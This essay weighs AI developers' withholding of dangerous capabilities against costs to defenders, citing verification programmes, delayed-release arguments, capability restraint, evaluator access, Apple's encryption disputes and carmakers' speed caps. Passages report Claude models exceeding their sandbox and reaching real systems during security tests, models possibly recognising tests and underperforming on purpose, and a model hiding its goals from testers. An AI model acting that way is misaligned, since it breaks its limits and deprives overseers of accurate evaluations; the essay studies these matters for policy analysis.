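Zvi blames Hugging Face for not using Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the safeguards for approved security staff, although Hugging Face never named the hosted models it had tried. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, complains that no leading developer offers incident responders a verified way round the safeguards. Her claim is too strong, because Anthropic had its programme and OpenAI had started one in February. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI's programme was growing to thousands of people and hundreds of teams. But a company that first applies during an attack may get its answer too late.

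Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access, which replaced a single level in October 2026.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
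| Specialized | The riskiest tests, on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

Verification works because it lowers p, the share of requests that are harmful. If vetting reduces misuse from one request in 10,000 to one in a million, the classifier in the table's second row would stop about 10,000 harmless requests for each harmful one, so it makes sense to loosen it for verified users. But a verified account is worth more to a thief, so Anthropic requires strong login security and makes organisations replace the keys their software uses at least every seven days.

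These conditions exclude many people with good reasons to apply. Users on the free plan can't join. An independent researcher can join the Defense tier but not the one that allows exploits. Most organisations that use Claude through Amazon Bedrock have to wait, because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review the programme requires. Anyone who won't let Anthropic keep their data needs an exemption. A testing firm may need to be a year old to qualify, and a firm that works for clients needs separate approval for each service. Anthropic reviews the top tier with the US government, which may put off some foreign infrastructure operators.

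Each condition has a sensible purpose, but together they favour established organisations that have the paperwork. The same is true in biology, where OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to select institutions that have service agreements with it. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction for some researchers". Anthropic has since started its own verification programme for life scientists.

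### Defenders outside the programme

Restricted access can leave one organisation without a tool that another has, though both face the same attackers. A hospital that wasn't part of Project Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview to search its own systems for flaws. It did get some protection indirectly, because if Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw, every customer who installs the update benefits. Those updates don't protect software the hospital wrote itself or old equipment that no longer gets updates.

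A developer can reduce this inequality by sharing the model's output without giving users direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner for business customers that runs Mythos 5 in the background. The customer gets a list of flaws with suggested repairs but can't ask the model to write an exploit. Other security companies are building Mythos 5 into their products in the same way. This is safer than direct access, but it depends on customers scanning only their own code, because a detailed list of flaws is also useful to an attacker.

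Anthropic has also offered $35 million in credits to groups that secure open-source software. Hoodline's *Claude Cash Blitz* (2026) reports up to $15 million more for American state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with awards of up to $100,000 for smaller governments. At $100,000 each, that would fund 150 awards, and the country has about 90,000 local governments. Credits also pay only for the model's work, but Glasswing had a greater shortage of people to make repairs.

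### The gap between internal and public models

The costs so far fall on users who can't get a capability. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post written while Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026, is concerned with what happens inside a company that has a model nobody else can use. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues as follows:

1. A company uses a new model internally to help develop a more capable successor.
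2. The successor's goals depend on the model that did the research. If that model has goals nobody intended, or serves only a few people, the successor may do so too.
3. By the time the successor is ready for release, it may be able to hide its goals from testers or outmanoeuvre the people who want to stop it. Rivals also put the company under pressure to release it.
4. A safety check before public release therefore comes too late. The company needs to intervene before it uses the earlier model for research.

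Delaying a model's release also has drawbacks. Outside researchers can't study the best model, so fewer people can notice its faults. The public and most officials judge AI by older models and have less time to react to what is coming. The company's staff have abilities that nobody outside can match, which concentrates power in the company. According to the post, giving the model to a few partners misses most of the benefits of a public release. The post tentatively recommends delaying release only if the company also slows development and internal use.

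The four steps are a good reason to check a model before the company relies on it for research. They don't show that releasing it to the public would help, because a company can sell a model and still use it to build the next one. The case for prompt release depends on how much outsiders would learn from it and whether they would act on it. Three days after Fable 5's launch, the government already had a report of a way past its safeguards, so outsiders can find problems quickly. But the report came from Amazon, a Glasswing partner, which suggests that selected outsiders can do some of this checking without a public release.

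According to the post, the risk of catastrophe from models at Mythos's level is quite low, and delay would probably reduce misuse for weeks or months but perhaps not over several years. However, Anthropic said in August that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor, such as someone developing a biological weapon, significant help that they could not find elsewhere. The post acknowledges that defence is probably harder in biology than in cybersecurity, and that refusals in biology do less harm to defenders. A public model with its most dangerous biology skills blocked would address much of both concerns, but outside researchers could not study those skills.

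A possibly greater harm from public release, according to the post, is that it speeds up AI development. Rivals can use the model in their own research or train on its answers, which gives everyone less time to make the next models safe. Delaying public releases could also, by the post's argument, be a step towards delaying internal use, in which case the delay might be worthwhile even if it does some harm at first.

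### Accidents with models that the public couldn't use

Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged in November that keeping a model internal doesn't by itself make it safe. The company had already had accidents with models running without their usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The tests were meant to take place in a simulated environment without internet access, and the models' instructions said they had none. But an outside partner had set up the environment wrongly, so the models could reach the internet. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

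Anthropic found two faults in the models' behaviour. The models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real so that they could keep believing they were in a simulation. They were also willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models, and paused its own for a shorter time. It also stopped some riskier kinds of training for several weeks and built a classifier that ends a test if a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access.

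Because such tests run without safeguards, Fable 5's customers had a better-protected model than the experts testing for danger. This supports the post's claim that a company should worry about a model well before it goes on sale. It doesn't support earlier release, since the company would still have to run the tests. The better remedy is to secure the tests, as Anthropic did afterwards.

### Being able to slow down

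If the danger begins with development, a developer or government may need the ability to slow development itself. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this capability restraint. He argues that making AI safe takes time, and that in some realistic cases people will survive only if development slows enough to allow that time. He therefore wants governments and companies to build this ability now, so that they can use it if the evidence of danger gets stronger.

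Carlsmith weighs the harm of delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) against the reduction in AI risk. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks that is easy to achieve for the first few years, when researchers can still make the simplest improvements.

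The same calculation limits how long a delay can be worthwhile. If the total risk from AI is 1%, even a delay that removes all of it is worthwhile only if it lasts at most 10 years by the 0.1% figure, or 16 months by the 0.75% figure. Someone who thinks the risk is that low can't consistently ask for a pause of several decades.

Carlsmith is also more hopeful than Tan about races between countries. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% chance of human extinction, against 60% if its rival builds it first. If neither hurries, the chance is 10%. A country that expects its rival to race should race too, because 50% is better than 60%. If it expects the rival to hold back, racing would raise the risk by 40 percentage points, so it should probably hold back as well. Tan's model assumes the rival always goes ahead, so it leaves out the outcome in which both hold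 back.

Limits on AI development would probably weaken over time, because governments can keep track of large data centres but can't easily see improvements in training methods. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. He concludes that an international pause could last a few years but would be hard to sustain for decades.

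Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that enforcing it worldwide could put too much power in the hands of one country or one joint project. *Beware delaying public deployment* raises the same concern about a company that keeps its best model to itself. Carlsmith expects domestic regulation to carry less of this risk, because a country can require its companies to prove their models safe without controlling any models itself. He also warns that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian rivals if only the democracies slow down.

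### Keeping governments' options open

A government can prepare to act without yet restricting anything. *Radical Optionality*, an April 2026 paper by Winter and Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and rapidly build the means to regulate it well later. They assume that within ten years AI may change society as much as the industrial revolution did, that nobody knows what its abilities and risks will be, that governments will have to oversee it to some degree because of its military uses, and that building the capacity to do so takes years.

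The reasoning resembles quasi-option value, except that the hard-to-reverse decision here is a law. Winter and Bullock cite a 2024 California bill that would have applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from one whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would rather let an agency update such definitions than fix them in a statute.

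Most of their proposals are about information and people. Companies would report their test results to the government, outside auditors would check their safety plans, and the law would protect employees who report serious dangers. Governments would also pay more for experts, test models themselves and help companies protect their weights from theft. Protecting weights matters for withholding in particular, because a company can't withhold a model that a foreign state has already stolen.

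Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on this. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the money. Like the argument for a faster car, theirs has no stopping point, because it would justify almost any programme with a small chance of helping. Governments also compete for a limited number of experts, so each expert who joins a regulator stops working on safety somewhere else.

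Winter and Bullock do recognise that a government's unused power can cause harm, because officials with new powers may look for reasons to use them or turn them against political opponents. They therefore favour measures, such as testing models, that help a government protect people without making it much better at threatening them, and they left wider emergency powers out of their proposals.

Two months later, the Commerce Department used its strong powers to impose export controls on Fable 5 with little preparation. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the department's centre for testing AI, later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. With more staff and an agreed procedure, they might have been able to tell the department this before it issued the order.

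## What makes a decision to withhold believable?

When a company announces that it is withholding a dangerous capability, outsiders rarely know what the product could do without the limit, or how long the limit will last. Five questions help them decide how far to believe the company:

1. Is the maker unable to provide the capability, or just unwilling?
2. Does withholding it cost the maker anything?
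3. Does a rule bind the maker, or is it free to change its mind?
4. Can outsiders check?
5. Does the maker gain commercially from the limit?

### Unable or unwilling

Until 2014, Apple could copy much of the data on a locked iPhone if police sent it the phone with a warrant. That September it released iOS 8, a version of the phone's software in which the encryption key depends on the owner's passcode and a number built into the phone's chip. Apple has neither, so it can't read a locked phone for the police or anyone else, which gives people less reason to bribe or threaten its staff.

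In 2016 the FBI wanted to read the work phone of one of two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone, an iPhone 5c, belonged to the attacker's employer, the county government, which agreed to the search. Apple had already handed over the online backups it could read. In February a judge ordered Apple to write special software that would let the FBI guess the passcode as often and as fast as the phone's hardware allowed. An iPhone takes about 80 milliseconds to check a guess, so a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 13 minutes. The phone's main protection was therefore Apple's software, which slowed the guessing and could erase the data after ten failures. Only Apple could replace that software, because iPhones won't run a version without Apple's digital signature.

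So Apple couldn't read the phone, but it could write software to remove the obstacle, and it refused. It argued that the same software could open other phones, and that the law didn't allow a court to make a company write it. No higher court ruled on the dispute, because the FBI dropped the case in March after an outside company got into the phone. In a New York drug case at about the same time, the phone ran older software, and Apple could have extracted the data itself. There, Apple was unwilling rather than unable to help, so the owner's privacy depended on a judge, who sided with Apple.

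Apple could still read most of what people backed up to iCloud, its online storage service. In December 2022 it began offering Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that creates and stores the encryption keys on users' devices. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* explains that Apple can't read an account with this feature turned on, even if it receives a lawful request.

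In January 2025 the British government secretly served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order that makes a company keep the ability to hand over data. FIPR, a British technology policy group, says in its *Explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025) that the notice covered Apple's users worldwide and that companies may not reveal such notices. The Washington Post revealed it in February, and Apple withdrew its Advanced Data Protection encryption feature in Britain instead of building a way into it.

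American officials announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. Britain then issued another order, for British users only. Apple went back to court over it, Constantin (2026) reports in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*. On 19 November, three judges of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that the government had served Apple with a notice, which ministers had refused to admit for almost two years (*Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others*, 2026). The judges have not decided whether the notice is lawful and will hear that question in the first half of 2027, according to Martin (2026) in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*.

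A government may therefore order a maker that can't comply to change its product so that it can. But Apple could not do that quietly, because users in Britain could see that the feature had gone. If Apple had held a key all along, it could have opened accounts in secret. A promise is more believable when the maker is unable to break it, partly because the maker would first have to change the product, often visibly.

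### The argument for keeping a key

People who want Apple to keep a key call this exceptional access, meaning that the company can read the data but does so only when a judge approves. Martin quotes the British government's argument that a judge can already authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that "the online world is no different". In 2018 two senior technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, added that without such a system the police have to hack suspects' devices. To do that, a government has to keep secret the software flaws it should be getting fixed. The officials also doubted that criminals would simply move to another service.

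This is one of the strongest forms of the argument for a spare capability, because the need is real and the judge is meant to ensure that only people with a good reason use the key.

Fifteen security researchers replied in 2015 that nobody knows how to build such a system safely at the scale of the internet. A key that opens everyone's data attracts thieves, and the company can't lock it away because staff have to use it often. The extra machinery also adds flaws. And if a company can open accounts for Britain, other governments will demand the same. The American digital rights group EFF (2025) therefore thinks the order for British users alone is no better than the original one.

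Intruders have misused systems like this. In 2004 and 2005 they tapped the phones of about 100 people in Greece, including the prime minister, by switching on software for court-ordered wiretaps in Vodafone's telephone exchanges. Vodafone had not paid for the software and was not using it. In 2024 American officials found that Chinese state hackers had broken into US phone companies and copied information that police had requested under court orders.

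Suppose a key opens 100 million accounts and police use it on 10,000 of them a year. If the chance of theft is one in 10,000 a year, the expected number of accounts exposed to thieves is also 10,000 a year. A police search and an exposed account shouldn't count equally, since a thief won't read every account and a terrorist's messages may matter far more than most people's holiday photos. If one lawful search is worth the exposure of 100 accounts, the key is worth keeping as long as the chance of theft is below 1% a year.

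Apple has held the keys to ordinary iCloud backups for years, and nobody is publicly known to have stolen them. So the researchers haven't ruled out that a well-run company could stay below 1%. Their case is much stronger for phone networks and small firms, which the same law would also require to keep keys.

AI developers are rarely unable, in Apple's sense, to provide what they withhold. Anthropic can switch off Fable 5's classifiers at any time, and it does so for Mythos 5 customers. Leaving cyber training out of Opus 5 made that model worse at exploits, but Anthropic still has Mythos 5. Users who rely on such a limit depend on the company choosing to keep it, so the other questions matter more for AI than for phones.

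### What withholding costs the maker

A limit that costs its maker nothing is weak evidence that the maker cares about the danger. A company with no interest in safety would withhold a capability if the good publicity were worth more than the lost sales. Volvo expected to lose some customers over its 180 km/h cap, which made the cap more convincing than a limit that no buyer would notice.

Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for 63 days and promised its partners up to $100 million in free use. But the announcement was also very good advertising, because every large company learned from it that Anthropic had a model too powerful to sell. It is hard to say whether the advertising was worth more than the lost sales and free use.

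OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to interpret, because no company would want customers to read that its new model was deceptive. OpenAI lost a product launch and got embarrassing headlines, though the loss was limited because it had another model ready in November.

Cost is only evidence that the maker is sincere. A sincere maker can still be wrong about the danger.

### A rule or a judgement

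Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company assesses its models for catastrophic risk and how it responds to the results. In a footnote to the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic explains that its decision not to make the model generally available "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic was worried about hacking, but the assessment under the policy covered chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developer's intentions, and the automation of research.

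A company that only followed the policy could therefore have put Mythos Preview on sale in April. Discretion was safer than the policy in this case because the people who wrote the policy had not foreseen which skill would become dangerous first.

The drawback is that outsiders couldn't predict what Anthropic would do next. The company said it needed better safeguards before releasing models of this class, but it didn't publish a date or a test the safeguards had to pass. A volunteer with a backlog of flaws to fix couldn't tell whether they had two months or two years.

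Rivals also have to guess whether a developer will withhold a capability. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to release now or wait a year, waiting was better only if the chance of a rival causing the same harm was below one third. If the rival has a rule against such releases and breaks it one time in ten, waiting is better. If the rival decides case by case and the developer thinks the odds are even, the developer should release at once. A rival that decides case by case may be just as cautious in practice, but its caution does less good if other developers can't rely on it.

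A company can get most of the benefit of both rules and judgement by treating its rule as a minimum and using its judgement only to be stricter, as Anthropic did in April. Outsiders can then rely on the minimum, at least until the company rewrites it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists two updated thresholds among the changes to the company's policy.

### Safe because it can't

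The commonest argument that an AI model is safe is what researchers call an inability argument. It runs like this:

1. To cause a certain catastrophe, the model would have to be able to do certain tasks.
2. In tests, it can't do them.
3. So it can't cause the catastrophe, whatever it or its user wants.

Outsiders like this argument because they can check it with access to the model and some hard tasks. They don't have to trust the developer's safeguards or know anything about the model's goals.

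Tests can show that a model lacks an ability only if the model fails them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5 before the model's launch in June. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, so METR (2026) could not set an upper limit on its abilities with these tasks alone. METR still thought that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

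A model may fail a test because the testers didn't bring out its full ability, or because it recognised the test and did badly on purpose. In its August report, Anthropic concedes that its models may have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models get larger. In April, Anthropic was already less confident that Mythos Preview was below its threshold for automating AI research than it had been for any earlier model.

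The faster models improve, the sooner any such argument stops holding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At the new pace, a safety margin that would have lasted a year would last about six months.

Once a model can do the dangerous tasks, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards would stop the model, or that the model wouldn't try. Both claims depend on evidence from inside the company, such as training records and monitoring logs.

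Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July. They based this judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

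Anthropic can quote METR's agreement that the risk was low, but METR's reason gets weaker with each better model, so the conclusion shouldn't be assumed to hold for the next one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

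OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results.

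| Assessment | What the evaluators can see | What the company can do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | The internal version of the report | Veto or redact it; Anthropic did neither |
| METR's November assessment of research at Anthropic | The internal report and much other private data | Redact it; Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
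| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, records and staff | Request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

METR saw far more for its November assessment than for its October review, but could show the public less of what it saw. Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they relied on redacted evidence. But readers can't check the reasoning themselves, so they have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

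Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take back. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

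METR's reviews partly address this concern, because an evaluator afraid to offend its host would hardly publish such findings. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted in November that the risk from July's models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

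Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A supervisor can legally force a bank to change what it does, while METR can only publish, and Anthropic, which invited it in, could ask it to leave. The public would at least notice if that happened, so the arrangement makes it more embarrassing for Anthropic to lower its standards but doesn't prevent it.

Critics say OpenAI hasn't given the access Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he welcomes the choice of assessors. Each team gets the access that OpenAI has agreed to for that team's questions. A visitor with a list of approved documents is much less likely than an employee to stumble on a problem that nobody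 was looking for.

Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, which helps readers see where to be suspicious.

### What the law makes companies publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They can black out trade secrets if they describe the kind of information removed and explain why. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report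 serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

Neither law specifies which capabilities a company must withhold. The company writes its own framework, and under the Californian law it can weaken that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This still turns a voluntary policy into one a company can't quietly ignore. It would have made no difference to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's policy didn't require the company to hold the model back.

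The public learns least about models that a company keeps to itself. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it makes a model available to others. For models that only its staff use, the developer sends the state summaries of its risk assessments, which the state keeps confidential. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview was its first for a model it wasn't making generally available.

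### Who gains from the limit

In 2016 the US Justice Department suggested that Apple was refusing to help the FBI unlock a phone because it wanted to protect its business model and brand. Apple certainly uses privacy to sell phones. But the FBI couldn't get into this phone without paying someone else to do it, so people could believe it was hard to open without trusting Apple's motives. Motives matter more when outsiders can't check the limit itself, which was part of the problem with the accusation that e-bike power caps favour Bosch.

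The hidden limit in Fable 5, which weakened the model's answers about building advanced AI, had the same problem. Anthropic had disclosed the limit in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that an outcry began within hours of the launch on 9 June 2026.

Anthropic estimated, in a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations used the model as much as the average customer, the limit would affect at least 30% of their requests. AI laboratories probably use it far more than average, so the true share is likely to be lower, but the limit could still affect a large part of some researchers' work.

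Those researchers included Anthropic's competitors. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". The critics also included safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic. The criticism came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to go public.

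Anthropic ended the secrecy by the next day. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, and apologised. Anthropic kept the limit but added a notice to the user. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

Making the limit visible lets users count how often it affects them and complain when it is wrong, but it doesn't answer Howard's objection. If AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous, it is dangerous at Anthropic too, and a limit that slows only the company's rivals looks the same whether the motive is safety or market share. Anthropic could reply that it monitors its own research and can't monitor anyone else's. A safety motive would be easier to believe if Anthropic also limited how its own staff use the model for that research and let METR report on whether they complied.

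## Do voluntary limits survive competition?

The hidden limit in Fable 5 angered other AI researchers because it slowed them down. Makers usually worry instead that a limit will send their customers to a rival without one. Carmakers and motorcycle makers have faced this problem for decades, and have sometimes responded by agreeing on a shared limit.

| Limit | Began | Who stayed outside | Outcome |
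|---|---|---|---|
| German carmakers, 250 km/h | 1987 | Porsche | Still standard on many cars, though buyers can pay to raise it |
| Japanese carmakers, 280 PS of engine power | About 1989 | Foreign makers | Ended in 2004 |
| Motorcycle makers, 300 km/h | 2000 | A few makers, later on | Mostly still in place |
| Volvo, 180 km/h | 2020 | Nearly every other carmaker | No sign that Volvo has dropped it |

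### The German 250 km/h agreement

BMW began limiting its cars to 250 km/h in 1987, when it launched a 7 Series with a 12-cylinder engine. Some German politicians wanted a general speed limit on the autobahn, and according to Just Auto, the voluntary cap defused their effort. Mercedes, Audi and others adopted the cap too. The makers gave up speeds that hardly any drivers used, and in return their customers could still legally drive at 250 km/h.

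Murray (2020), in *Does Volvo’s new 112mph speed restriction actually matter?*, thinks every autobahn might have a limit today if carmakers had not adopted their voluntary limit of 250 km/h. Nobody can test that, but the threat of a legal limit was real and remains. Fortune (2020) reported that slightly more than half of Germans wanted a limit of 130 km/h. A spokesperson for Daimler, which then owned Mercedes, replied that the company preferred "not to restrict customers, but offer products they want", even though it had restricted most of them to 250 km/h for some 30 years.

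By about 2005, carmakers were starting to abandon the agreement. Porsche's Boxster, with a fairly modest six-cylinder engine, could do 256 km/h and overtake much more expensive cars. Few people bought the fastest models, but European Rubber Journal's *Carmakers are dropping 250kph speed limiters* notes that the profit on each one was high. Mercedes let buyers of its AMG models ask for a top speed of 280 or 300 km/h. BMW was preparing to raise the limit on its M models, and stressed that a separate company made them.

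No carmaker wanted to be seen dropping the limit first. Audi had quietly sold a few cars limited to 280 km/h as a test. Lexus planned to drop the limit from two models, but an executive told reporters, "We are waiting for Audi to make the leap." Many owners had already removed the limit themselves by replacing the chip that controlled the engine.

Makers can now charge customers to raise the cap. BMW sells a package that raises the limit on cars such as the M3 to 290 km/h and includes a driving course. The course makes this a weak form of restricted access, but payment is evidence only that the buyer wants the speed. Selling the package probably helps the 250 km/h limit survive on ordinary cars, because the customers who would complain most can pay for a higher one.

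### Japan's 280 PS ceiling

Japanese carmakers had limits on both top speed and engine power. The News Wheel's *Moments in Car History* dates the first to the 1970s, when the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) suggested limiting cars to 180 km/h because of street gangs who ignored traffic rules. In the late 1980s, when more than 10,000 people a year were dying on Japan's roads, JAMA also asked makers to keep engines to about 280 PS (276 horsepower).

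A car needs only around 100 PS to reach 180 km/h on a flat road. In a car that already had the limiter, the power ceiling could therefore affect only acceleration, not top speed.

Makers kept the official figure at 276 horsepower but built stronger engines. The Nissan Skyline GT-R of around 2000 produced 330 to 340 horsepower on test rigs, according to Garage Dreams' *Why Are Japanese Cars Limited To 276hp?*. The News Wheel gives a figure nearer 320 for a Skyline GT-R. These are enthusiasts' figures and test rigs vary, but measurement error alone can't explain an excess of 16% to 23%. European e-bike makers can sell a motor that peaks at 750 W as a 250 W one because the law counts only sustained power. Nissan couldn't justify the gap this way, because its official figure was supposed to be the engine's maximum.

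Foreign makers had never accepted the ceiling, so Japanese buyers could get a more powerful Porsche or Mercedes. According to a translated newspaper report from June 2004, posted in the forum thread *Since the "Gentlemen's agreement" has expired*, the industry complained that building separate versions for Japan and for export was inefficient. It also complained that engineers had designed brakes and suspension around 280 PS, which held back their cars abroad.

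In July 2004 JAMA's chairman, Itaru Koeda, called for an end to the agreement and said the association had found no relationship between speed and road deaths. That is hard to believe. It is more plausible that engine power and road deaths are unrelated, but the agreement was a poor test of this, because deaths had fallen while makers were adding airbags and anti-lock brakes, and some of the cars that supposedly complied were well over the limit.

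In October 2004, Honda launched the Legend, a luxury saloon with 300 PS, and planned to sell 500 a month in Japan (Honda, 2004). According to Car Throttle's *The Japanese Gentleman's Agreement Explained*, every maker had known that once one of them officially exceeded the agreed power limit, the others would follow, and they soon did.

The 180 km/h limiter outlasted the power ceiling. Carlist.my's *'180kmh' Is Volvo's Magic Number. But Why Bother?* reports that cars built for Japan still had it in 2020. Japan's highest speed limit is 120 km/h, so the limiter blocks only speeds that are already illegal on the road. A maker that cheated would also be easy to catch. To allow legitimate use of higher speeds, Nissan's 2007 GT-R lets the driver switch off the limiter when satellite navigation shows that the car is at an approved racetrack.

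### The motorcycle makers' truce

In the 1990s motorcycle makers competed to sell the world's fastest bike. Honda's Super Blackbird could do 176 mph (283 km/h). Suzuki's Hayabusa beat it in 1999, and a magazine test measured the Hayabusa at 194 mph (312 km/h), according to Jalopnik's *The History Of The Gentlemen's Agreement That Capped Motorcycle Speed*. Amid rumours of new laws and import bans, the European and Japanese makers agreed to stop at 186 mph (300 km/h) from 2000, according to the National Motor Museum's *Suzuki GSX1300R Hayabusa*. Kawasaki admitted that its new ZX-12R could have gone faster.

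A few makers have since exceeded the limit. The Italian company MV Agusta named a road bike after its claimed top speed of 312 km/h, and Kawasaki sells a much faster bike that is legal only on tracks. But most makers, including Suzuki with the current Hayabusa, still cap their bikes at 299 or 300 km/h.

The agreement did little for safety. Slowing a bike from 312 to 300 km/h removes less than 8% of its kinetic energy, and both speeds are far above any speed limit. But it ended an expensive contest over top speed. Only one maker at a time could hold the record, while an import ban would have hurt all of them. A limit like this is fairly easy to keep because makers give up little and can still compete on acceleration, handling and lap times.

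### Volvo goes alone

Volvo unilaterally limited its new cars to 180 km/h in 2020. Volvo Cars' *Every Volvo model now comes with a 180kph speed limit* (2020) argues that above certain speeds, in-car safety technology and good road design can no longer prevent severe injuries. The company wanted to start a discussion about makers' responsibilities, "even if this means losing potential customers". Mahoney's *All Volvo cars now limited to 180km/h* (2020) reports that Volvo was under pressure from buyers in Germany and is thought to have considered an even lower cap.

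The safety argument for a cap is sound, but it doesn't explain why the cap should be 180 km/h. A car at that speed has about eight times the kinetic energy it would have at 64 km/h, a common crash-test speed, so no airbag will save a driver who hits a wall. It still has only about half the energy it would have at 250 km/h, and it needs much less road to stop. Carlist.my offers a better reason for the number, which is that automatic braking might soon be able to prevent crashes from 180 km/h but would take much longer to do so from higher speeds.

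Some customers threatened to cancel their orders over Volvo's 112-mph limit. Motor1's *Tuners Have Already Fiddled With Volvo's 112-MPH Top Speed Limiter* reported that the German tuning company Heico Sportiv soon announced software that would raise the limit by 30 to 70 km/h, enough to restore the previous top speed. Unlike the German makers, Volvo didn't offer to remove the limit itself. Owners who wanted it gone had to find and pay a tuner, which many people won't do for a speed they rarely use.

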